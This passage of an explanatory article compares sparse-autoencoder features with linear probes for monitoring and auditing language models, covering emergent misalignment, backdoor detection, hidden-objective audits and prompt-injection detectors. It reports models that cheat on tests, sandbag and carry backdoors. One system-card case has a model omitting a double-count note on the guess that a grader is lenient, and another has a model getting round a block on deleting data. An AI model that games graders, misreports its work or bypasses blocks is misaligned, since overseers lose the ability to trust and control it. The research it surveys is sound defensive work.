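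The engineer can also do worse by choosing an SAE probe. Suppose the best ordinary classifier scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. The engineer picks the SAE probe and loses 0.03 on the test data. When training data was plentiful, the engineer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

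Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because an SAE loses information and a probe trained on plenty of data does not need one. They hoped SAEs would do better under four harder conditions.

| Condition | How they created it | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding them |
| Class imbalance | Between 5% and 95% of examples in one class | No average gain from adding them |
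| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

The researchers repeated all of this on Llama 3.1 8B, except the distribution shift, and again found no advantage to SAE probes. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but the engineer could not identify those datasets from validation scores reliably enough to benefit.

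The distribution shift results include a feature that is narrower than its label. The label was about mentions of living rooms, and the feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature did not fire on the French phrase, and it fired less strongly on every other language they tried than on English. Templeton and colleagues had found features that responded to the same idea in several forms, but an engineer cannot assume that any particular feature will do so.

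### How the comparison changes with a better baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at why Anthropic had found an advantage for SAE probes on prompts related to biological weapons. Anthropic used maximum pooling for both kinds of probe. This makes sense for features that represent concepts, but for a linear probe it takes the highest value of each number in the raw activation, and these numbers have no clear meaning on their own. This pooling worked poorly for linear probes when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

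They built a stronger alternative that learns which tokens matter. If xₜ is the activation for token t, the probe computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), where aₜ = softmaxₜ(xₜ·q)

The direction v scores each token for the concept, and the direction q determines how much each token counts. The softmax function makes the weights aₜ positive, with a sum of 1. If the weights on three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and their scores are 0, 5 and 1, the weighted sum is 4.1. The probe can therefore give most of the weight to a suspicious phrase in the middle of a long email.

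When every probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. On 60 datasets chosen at random, SAE probes with maximum pooling beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. Once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, the figure dropped to 8.7%. Anthropic's dataset may be one of the few that suit SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not check because they had no access to it. Still, a weak baseline probably explains part of Anthropic's result.

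They found a similar pattern when they used features to look for faults in datasets. In a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature appeared to fire on bad grammar, but it often fired on sentences that the dataset labelled as correct, such as "He will can go". Labels from a panel of three language models differed from the dataset's labels in about 25% of cases. Ordinary logistic regression also picked out wrongly labelled sentences, although the single feature classified them more accurately.

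In another dataset, of human and AI-written text, the researchers found a flaw by examining a feature that fired on punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. The researchers later found the same cue without an SAE by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. Features made the faults easier to find because public tools already supply labels and examples. They can also reveal several separate cues, while the probe method shows only the main pattern a probe has learned.

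### Replies to the negative results

SAEs were not designed to find a concept that someone has already defined and labelled. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues called the comparison unfair for this reason. An SAE might have a feature for the model's own concept of harm, which may differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. The commenter suggested testing whether features can predict the model's behavior, such as refusals.

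Probes seem to find useful directions that don't necessarily correspond to concepts the model uses. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* describes directions for harmful intent in 12 models. The direction learned from the last token was almost at right angles to the one learned with maximum pooling, and removing the first from the activations barely affected the second. This matters little for manipulated inputs, because a company wants an alarm for hidden instructions whatever concept the model has of them, but it matters more for fabricated decisions, where the question is what the model knew and how it reached its answer.

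Sam Marks, who doubts that these tests measure the quality of SAEs, thinks interpretability is most valuable where researchers cannot collect data that isolates what they want to detect. For example, a model might give the answer it thinks is correct, or the answer it thinks a person believes is correct. If the two answers are always the same in the training data, a probe cannot learn from the labels to tell these cases apart. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that this problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

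Smith and colleagues agree that a single task is weak evidence. SAEs may have failed only because the task suited them badly. The linear probe in their test was also already close to a perfect score, so SAEs could do almost no better. The 113 datasets are more informative because some are hard for every method. On one set of common-sense questions, for example, no probe scored much above 0.7. SAE probes still produced no average gain across the datasets.

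SAEs also deserve some credit for the linear probe's success in the DeepMind study. The researchers noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final detectors. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same false cues and done worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues suspect that simpler methods would have found these cues too, as they did for Kantamneni and colleagues. Because the flaw was in the text, an SAE from a different model could also have revealed it.

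### Why the features may have fallen short

Smith and colleagues suggest four possible causes of their result and suspect that more than one contributed. Better SAEs could fix some of these causes but not others.

Harmful intent may depend on many weak signals and on the labellers' judgement, rather than on a combination of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then lack a small set of features for it, while a linear probe could add up thousands of small contributions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) contains a result that fits this idea. In Gemma 3 1B, a linear probe could help predict whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, but no single SAE feature pointed in a similar direction. The closest had a cosine similarity of 0.198 with the probe, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. However, an SAE that had failed to learn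 a simple concept could produce the same result.

Two other possible explanations are that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or may have left some of them out. The improvement after training on chat data supports at least one of these, because the researchers changed the SAE and kept the task the same. The drop on rebuilt activations is evidence that the SAE left something out. Neither result shows how much of the gap comes from the SAE and how much from the concept itself.

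Experiments with artificial data show that a poor SAE is enough to produce a gap. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 known directions, so every concept was simple by design, but SAEs still made poor probes. The SAEs had only 4,096 features because the researchers believe that real models also contain more concepts than any SAE has features. In a different artificial test, from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs reconstructed activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance, but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

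The remaining explanation is that an SAE represents accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, so training a classifier on only a few features does not particularly favor the meaningful ones. This is less likely to be the main cause in the DeepMind study, because the researchers had already removed the false cues they found. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets. They had a language model rank features by how relevant their labels were, then dropped the least relevant. This improved the AUROC under distribution shift by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the datasets, much less than the SAE probes had lost. Labels were also an imperfect guide. In the living-room task, the feature ranked last was labeled as relating to laboratory equipment, yet it did slightly better on the French sentences than the feature for living rooms.

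Imperfect SAEs probably caused part of the gap in the DeepMind study. The data cannot show whether a better SAE would close the rest, because nobody knows how Gemma 2 represents harmful intent.

### Results with newer SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newest, the Matryoshka SAE, is trained to reconstruct activations from small groups of its features as well as from the whole dictionary, which helps preserve features for general concepts. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

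Some 2026 SAE designs have made single features much more useful. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) presents an SAE for Qwen3-8B that scores features by cosine similarity, which depends on an activation's direction and not its length. Across eight datasets, the average score of the best single feature rose from 0.667 with a standard SAE to about 0.81. This could help an alarm that relies on one labelled feature, but beating a standard SAE doesn't show that the feature would beat a linear probe.

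*Shaped SAEs* (2026) tests another new SAE design on the same 113 datasets. The new SAEs clearly beat earlier ones on a standard SAE benchmark but were only marginally better on these datasets. The paper describes this as consistent with the finding that SAE features offer little advantage there. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, SAE probes on Gemma 2 2B averaged at most about 84% accuracy across four ordinary text-classification tasks, while probes on the full activations averaged 86%. A modified SAE design made almost no difference.

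The toxicity detector in *Qwen-Scope* is harder to judge against linear probes, because the Qwen Team did not test one on the same data. They did show that the detector needs few labels, since it kept about 99% of its performance across 13 languages when they selected features with a tenth of the original data. But linear probes may not need many labels either, since 100 examples per class were enough to find the directions for harmful intent in the study of 12 models. Features chosen on English text also worked much worse in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic than in French and Russian.

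Not all the evidence favours linear probes. SAE features beat raw activations in a test on a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, so a company with a new model and a good SAE still has reason to compare the two on its own data.

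## The case for using features in audits rather than as alarms

Features may be more useful for investigating a model than for monitoring it in use. If a model handles refund requests by email, an alarm has to be right about each email, whereas an audit looks for faults in the model, such as a tendency to approve refunds for polite customers. A politeness feature that fires strongly before approvals would be only a lead, but auditors can check it by sending the model polite and blunt versions of the same email.

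An audit can therefore tolerate a much higher error rate than an alarm. If 10 of 100 suggested features lead to real faults, the auditors have wasted time on the other 90 but still found ten faults. An alarm with the same record would delay nine harmless refunds for every bad one it stopped. Missed cases also matter less in an audit. A feature that fires on a third of bad approvals can expose the fault over a few hundred test emails, but as an alarm it would let two thirds of the bad approvals through.

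The academic-formatting feature in Anthropic's bioweapons data was a lead of this kind, which the researchers confirmed by writing new prompts. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that works the same way. In one example, it uses interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommends bottled water too often, then checks whether the model does.

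### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues tested whether human auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. They gave the model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers want, and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

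That success rate does not show how much SAEs contributed, because the study also used two techniques that need no access to activations. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other has it continue text outside the chat format. Either can bring out information that the model conceals when it answers as an assistant. Such techniques are not always enough, though. In another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), models that deliberately did badly on tests could not be identified with access to their text alone.

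Sheshadri and colleagues measured what each tool adds. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and trained away most of the models' openness about these behaviours. A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

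With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using activations. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the target and took the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then removed features about syntax and tokens whose features had no common theme, and the agent received the labels of the remaining features.

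The SAE tool did help in one case, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, the SAE tool returned relevant features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of those features.

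The tool also listed one model's strongest features without comparing them with another model's. Many of those features would probably be just as strong in an ordinary version of Llama, so the list mixes signs of the hidden behaviour with unrelated features.

### Comparing a model before and after harmful training

OpenAI researchers had already used a comparison to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) makes a model malicious on subjects unrelated to that dataset. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank when they asked it for quick ways to make money.

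They looked for the cause in four steps:

1. Run 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and record the average value of each of the SAE's 2.1 million features.
2. Rank the features by how much their averages rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the model with each of these features, by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation of every token at that layer. A feature passes if adding it makes the original model malicious and subtracting it makes the fine-tuned model less so.
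4. Read the texts on which the remaining features fire most strongly, to work out what they represent.

Steering can also turn a model's answers into nonsense, so the researchers limited its strength to keep incoherent answers at 10% or less. They ended up with ten features. The most powerful one, called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters, and several of the others concern sarcasm. In their experiments, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

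The feature was also clearly more active in models that passed the behavioural test: when 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, its activity had risen but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of incorrect data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The early rise gives an auditor good reason to inspect the training data, but it is harder to count as a correct alarm because the model had not yet given a misaligned answer on the test.

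Steering shows that a feature can cause a behaviour, but a feature works as an alarm only if it fires when the behaviour occurs and rarely otherwise. The toxic persona feature also fires on novels with unpleasant characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem, because anything in the questions that activates the feature affects both models.

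Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that brought it out, and were looking for the effects of a short, narrow period of training. When they repeated the ranking without the test questions, using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But they did not test whether they could use steering to choose features without knowing which behaviour to look for.

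Ranking features only by how much they rise also misses some of the relevant ones. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the 1,000 features that had fallen most and found several that could make a misaligned model behave normally again when increased. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines the 200 largest changes in each direction, then selects features by hand from their labels. An auditor can make that kind of judgement, but the resulting list depends on which labels look suspicious to the person reading them.

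### Ranking features by their effect on an answer

A feature can change a great deal in fine-tuning without causing the bad behaviour. For example, training on bad health advice might make features about medicine more active. The features that do cause the behaviour may then rank below the top 1,000 and never be tested by steering. The comparison also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses both problems by estimating how much each feature contributed to a particular bad answer from a single model.

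An exact measurement would involve setting one feature's direction back to its average level, recalculating how probable the answer is, and repeating this for about 2 million features. They use an approximation that covers all the features at once. For a token with activation a and a feature with decoder direction d, the attribution is

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here ā is the average activation over many prompts, and (a − ā)·d measures how far the activation is above that average in the feature's direction. The vector g is the gradient of the loss, which shows how small changes in the activation would affect the loss. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable, so a positive δ means that the feature's direction helped to produce the answer.

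If the activation is 2 above average and g·d is −0.3, the attribution is 0.6. The researchers then repeat the calculation for an acceptable answer that the model gave to the same prompt. If g·d is 0.1 for that answer, the attribution is −0.2, and the difference between the two attributions is 0.8. They average these differences over the tokens of each prompt and over many pairs of answers, and test the 100 highest-ranked features by steering.

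Two tests compared the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by change in activation. One used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, with 35 pairs of answers, and the other used a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, with 148 pairs. In both tests, the top 100 by attribution included more features that could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same feature came first in both. It fires most strongly on emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it makes answers provocative and aggressive.

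Ranking features by attribution does not require a second model, but it still requires examples of the bad behaviour and of acceptable answers to the same prompts. It is also hard to turn into an alarm. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the feature values on that prompt are identical, and the difference in attribution comes entirely from the gradients. A monitor that checked only the feature values before the model answered could not predict which of the two answers it would give.

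The estimate is also inaccurate when a feature's effect levels off as the feature's value grows. It also uses the activation's position along the decoder direction instead of the feature's actual value, so a feature can rank highly without having fired.

### Backdoors that share features

Comparing two models can also expose a backdoor. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, gave a clean model and a backdoored copy the same prompts, each containing the trigger. Because the prompts were identical, any difference in the features had to come from the changes that installed the backdoor.

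On Qwen3-8B, they did this for three backdoors: one that made the model comply with harmful requests, one that made it refuse to work without a password, and one that made it print a threatening phrase. They took the ten features that changed most for each backdoor and kept the five that appeared on at least two of the lists. They then steered with these features on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature eliminated the effect of a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. Suppressing another reduced the success of a backdoor that corrupted sentiment ratings by 96%. Steering worked less well on a backdoor that the researchers had installed by editing the model's weights directly, where the best feature reduced success by 42%.

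A monitor in a deployed product could not repeat this search. A company that downloads a backdoored model may not have a clean copy, and it does not know the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so even comparing it with a clean copy would reveal little about what the backdoor does.

Features from a known backdoor might still help detect an unknown one. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-requests backdoor and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors. Its AUROC for separating prompts with a trigger from clean ones was 0.81 on Gemma 3 12B but only 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B. It did better than a single direction computed from raw activations on both models. The best individual feature did better than the classifier, with an AUROC of 0.87 on Gemma and 0.81 on Llama, but a company would have to know in advance which feature to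 use. Results like these could help an auditor decide which prompts to examine first, but they are too weak for a system that stops payments by itself.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how it tested the model, Anthropic reports that it experimented with SAE features, among other interpretability methods, as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features for strategic manipulation, security bypasses, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. Anthropic used gradients to identify which features mattered for the behaviour, as OpenAI's attribution method does.

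Later cards describe a different tool for this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an investigation with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates the activation at each token into a short text description. An SAE gives an investigator a list of labelled features, while an NLA produces text specific to each activation. Anthropic had used the same procedure for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

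The order of steps in the Opus 5 investigation fits the case for audits. Monitors of the model's behaviour first flagged concerning transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model. An investigator based on Claude then used the NLA to look for places where its descriptions conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or included things the model had not written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. The investigation was part of a pre-release assessment, so it does not show whether Anthropic also runs SAE features on customers' live traffic.

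In a task close to the refund case, the model was checking expenses and noticed that it would count one receipt twice. In its visible reasoning it planned to note the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without a note. At the same point in the reasoning, the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. In another case, the model got around a block on deleting data, and the descriptions suggested that it had represented the user as having approved this, although the user had not done so.

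People can sometimes confirm such a lead from other evidence. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes an early version of Opus 4.6 that occasionally answered English questions in other languages. An NLA helped researchers find the training data that caused this. It is much harder to confirm that a thought about a lenient grader caused the model to leave out a note.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help answer questions about what causes a model's behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary transcripts, edited the prompts, and reran the model to see whether each behaviour changed. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and one of the edits, and asked it to predict the result. Some predictors could also use an SAE, an NLA, or an activation oracle, which is a language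 model trained to answer questions about activations. None did better than a predictor that had only the text. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

The tools helped in some cases, but in others they missed the relevant information or pointed to the wrong cause. Their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. Training a model to have one specific behaviour may leave a narrow change that is easy to find, which would make those audits easier than investigating behaviour that arose without such training.

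Most of the behaviours in this test were simple, and the researchers think the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones, such as code written to fool a grader. They still consider the tools valuable but treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools' findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone. If SAE features for politeness and approval activate on the refund email, auditors still have to remove the polite phrases and run the model again to find out whether those phrases affected the decision.

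## Catching manipulated inputs of kinds not seen in training

A company can train a detector only on attacks that somebody has already collected. Suppose all its attacks come from a public collection of jailbreaks and all its harmless texts from an archive of business emails. A detector can then score almost perfectly by learning to tell the two collections apart, for example by their formatting. It may still miss a refund email with a hidden instruction, because the email looks like the harmless ones. Ordinary tests do not expose this problem because they use texts from the same collections as the training data.

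### Holding out one source at a time

Max Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured the effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks were direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections, and attempts to extract secrets such as passwords. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a detector could classify every prompt in these 11 datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from.

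Fomin merged two similar datasets and then, for each of the 17 sources, trained a linear probe on the other 16 and tested it on that source. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the sources and sets aside a fifth of the prompts at a time for testing. With whole sources held out, the AUROC fell to 0.912. It fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma 3 27B and from 0.998 to 0.829 on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 2B.

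These figures may slightly overstate the problem, because the held-out AUROC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may mean the same as 0.6 from another. But accuracy on individual sources also fell. On one mixed collection of attacks and harmless prompts, the probe was right 94.5% of the time when its training data included other prompts from that collection, and 69.1% of the time when it did not. On another, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. This large variation between sources may be why Google DeepMind's probe for harmful intent did so much better under distribution shift.

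Fomin also held out whole categories of attack, because a new source may contain only kinds of attack already seen in training. Accuracy on direct harmful requests dropped from 71.1% to 44.6% when the training data contained none. Accuracy on prompt injections barely changed when they were held out, from 62.3% to 61.6%, so the probe had gained almost nothing from training on injections from other sources. Adding a public injection dataset to the training data may therefore not enable a company's detector to recognise injections in its customers' emails.

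All the attacks in this test are fixed texts. Fomin does not test an attacker who keeps changing a prompt until the probe misses it. He cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, so detection rates against such an attacker would presumably be lower.

### Results by source

Fomin ran the same test with an SAE probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE with 131,072 features. The SAE probe's AUROC was 0.838, well below the linear probe's 0.912. The SAE was trained on layer 27 and the linear probe on layer 31, but this difference does not explain the gap, because a linear probe on layer 27 was slightly more accurate than the one on layer 31. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on seven of the held-out sources.

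| Held-out source | Contents | Linear probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of an agent's tools | 98.9% | 100% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% | 65.2% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables (95% attacks) | 63.1% | 26.1% |
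| Enron | Harmless business emails | 82.6% | 85.7% |

The first five sources contain only attacks, so their figures are detection rates. BIPIA also has a few harmless cases, so the SAE probe's detection rate there is between about 22% and 27%. BIPIA and LLMail are the closest to the refund case, and the SAE probe did much worse than the linear probe on both. The SAE probe also flagged about 14% of the harmless Enron emails.

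The SAE probe's overall accuracy was about seven points lower than the linear probe's, at 74.5% against 81.8%, but it was more accurate on nine of the 17 sources. BIPIA alone accounts for about five of the seven points because it is the largest source. An engineer could not have predicted from the type of attack where the SAE probe would fail. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, yet the probe caught 93% of one and 36% of the other.

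The perfect score on InjecAgent is weak evidence that the detector recognises injections. Every case in that source is an attack in which an agent calls a tool, so a detector that flagged all tool use would also score 100%. Results on this source varied widely across models. The linear probe caught 98.9% of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen 3.5 2B. On Llama 3.3 70B, the SAE probe again caught all of them, while a linear probe on the same layer caught 28.7%. Tests on harmless tool calls in the same format are needed to find out whether any of these detectors recognises the injection itself.

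On Gemma 3 27B, the overall order reversed: the SAE probe's accuracy was 76.2% and the linear probe's was 68.3%. Fomin reports this reversal in accuracy, not in AUROC, and the two can differ. Gemma's linear probe had a higher AUROC than Llama's even though its accuracy was more than 13 points lower, which suggests that it ranked prompts well but that the standard threshold of 0.5 was a poor fit for the new sources. The SAE probe may have been more accurate on Gemma partly because that threshold suited its scores better. On Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe was slightly more accurate, at 83.0% against 81.2%.

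Choosing a better threshold is difficult without examples from the new source. The best threshold for the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on another source. Even the best threshold would not have made the probe reliable on BIPIA, where its AUROC was only 0.655.

Despite these weaknesses, a linear probe can detect prompt injections better than some classifiers that analyse only the text. Fomin compared the probe with two such classifiers from Meta, LlamaGuard and PromptGuard 2. At a false alarm rate of 3%, the probe caught 60.4% of prompt injections and LlamaGuard caught 27.4%, although LlamaGuard caught far more of the direct harmful requests. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% of injections, fewer than the 37.3% caught by PromptGuard 2.

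### Shortcuts that people can find but not easily remove

An SAE probe has one advantage when it fails, because people can look at the features it used. If a feature helps only because it identifies one source, its weight should shrink when that source is missing from the training data. Fomin turned this idea into a measure called retention:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on every source, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight in a probe trained without source i. Suppose a feature's weight is 0.8 in the full probe, 0.78 without the Enron emails, and 0.024 without one collection of jailbreaks. The ratios are 0.975 and 0.03. Retention is the lowest ratio, 3%, so nearly all of the feature's weight depends on that collection. Negative retention means that the feature is evidence for an attack in one probe and evidence against it in the other.

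Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 50% or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma 3 27B (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 30% and 56% with a cut-off of 70%. A quick check of firing rates would have missed some shortcuts, since six of the 14 on Llama fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. One of those six had a retention of 3%.

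Removing the shortcuts hardly helped. On the sources that contain both attacks and harmless text, the SAE probe's average AUROC on Llama was 0.867 before Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features and 0.866 afterwards. On Gemma, removing the 22 shortcuts raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Many other features seem to carry the same information about a prompt's source. A separate classifier using SAE features was 96.6% accurate at identifying which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from.

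This weakens the claim that people can repair a detector by reading its features. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers saw no improvement on human-written prompts when they removed the academic-formatting feature from their bioweapons classifier. After an engineer deletes a suspicious feature, the probe may still use the same false cue through other features. Fomin tried giving some sources or categories more weight, balancing the classes, and training the detector to ignore which source a prompt came from, but none of these closed the gap. He did not try adding harmless training examples in the same format as the attacks.

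Some of the information that identifies a source also seems to help detect attacks. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the source, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy on individual sources changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

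A feature can also have low retention without being a false cue. Mosscap consists of attempts to extract a password, so a feature for requests about passwords could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out, even if it responds to exactly what makes those prompts attacks. Weight can also move between two features that fire on the same texts, leaving one with low retention even though the probe has learned nothing wrong. Conversely, a false cue that several sources share could keep its weight whichever one is left out. Low retention is therefore a reason to examine a feature further.

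The feature labels in an alert can also be hard to interpret. In one of Fomin's examples, a jailbreak asks the model to play an AI from a parallel universe and explain how to make "energetic materials". Features labelled as toxic role-play, persona role-play and explosives contributed to the alert, as a reviewer would expect. But three of the ten largest contributions came from features labelled as non-English text or encoding, garbled characters, and multilingual text, although the prompt is in plain English. A reviewer could not tell from these labels whether the features fired wrongly or the labels were too narrow.

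Fomin suggests ranking the features in an alert by value × weight × retention. A feature with a value of 2, a weight of 0.8 and a retention of 3% would then count for 0.048 instead of 1.6. The new ranking changed the top 20 features for 98% of the 1,000 prompts he checked. It affects the alert's explanation but not its verdict. He did not test whether people find the new rankings more useful, leaving that to future work.

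### Detecting an injection long after it appears

An agent may process an email, carry out several other steps, and approve the refund hundreds of tokens later. By then, the features that fired on a hidden instruction may no longer be active. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this with features that have a memory. Each feature j has a state hⱼ, which the SAE updates at every token t:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

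Here aⱼ(t) is the feature's value on the current token, and λⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the state fades. The SAE learns a separate λ for each feature in training. If λ is 0.9 and a feature has a value of 10 on one token and 0 afterwards, its state is 1.0, then 0.9, then 0.81, halving about every seven tokens. The researchers call the 1% of features with the highest λ "slow" and the 50% with the lowest λ "fast".

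The researchers tested the idea on transcripts of agents that used Llama 3.3 70B for banking, travel and office tasks. They trained probes on the separate monitor model's activations at the last token of the untrusted material, which contained an injection in some transcripts. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, at points up to 350 tokens later.

The comparison included raw activations, several kinds of SAE, and the slow and fast features of the new SAE. The fast features and the standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at the end of the untrusted material. Their accuracy fell towards chance later in the transcript, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

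Memory alone probably cannot explain this. One of the slow features has a λ of 0.918, so its state halves about every eight tokens. After 350 tokens, almost nothing of the original firing would remain. The feature can carry a signal that far only if it keeps firing, which would mean that the monitor's later activations still contain information about the injection. The researchers also suspect that repeated firing plays a part.

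The result may also depend on how the probes were trained. A linear probe trained on raw activations from many points in the transcript might be more reliable than one trained at a single point. A company could run an ordinary probe on every token and keep its highest score. If the probe flagged the email when the agent first processed it, the flag would remain when the agent came to approve the refund. The slow features would be more useful to a monitor that runs only when the agent is about to act.

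The experiment varied the distance from the injection, not the kind of attack. All the attacks belonged to two standard types from AgentDojo, a public test for AI agents, so the result does not show that slow features would respond to an unfamiliar type.

### An attack's presence and its success

The researchers used only failed attacks, because a probe could have detected successful ones from an obvious malicious action, such as a transfer of money, without detecting the injection. Their probes therefore learned to separate failed injections from transcripts with no injection. With this training data, the probes could learn to detect an injection but not whether the agent obeyed it.

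For the company that handles refunds, detecting an injected instruction is different from detecting whether the agent obeyed it. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to approve the refund, and the agent ignores it but approves the refund because the item really was damaged. A good injection detector will still raise an alarm. That helps a security team that wants to know who is attacking the system, but a reviewer can't determine from the alarm whether the approval was sound. A detector of obedience would need training examples in which every email contains an injection and only some of the agents follow it. An advantage of detecting the injection itself is that this can be done before the agent acts.

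The labels in *When Benchmarks Lie* also describe the prompt and not the model's response, as did those in DeepMind's test on harmful requests. This matters because models can detect an attack and still comply. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, cite a study by Zou and colleagues (2023) in which the model represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. A feature for harmful requests could therefore fire correctly on a jailbreak without indicating whether the jailbreak worked.

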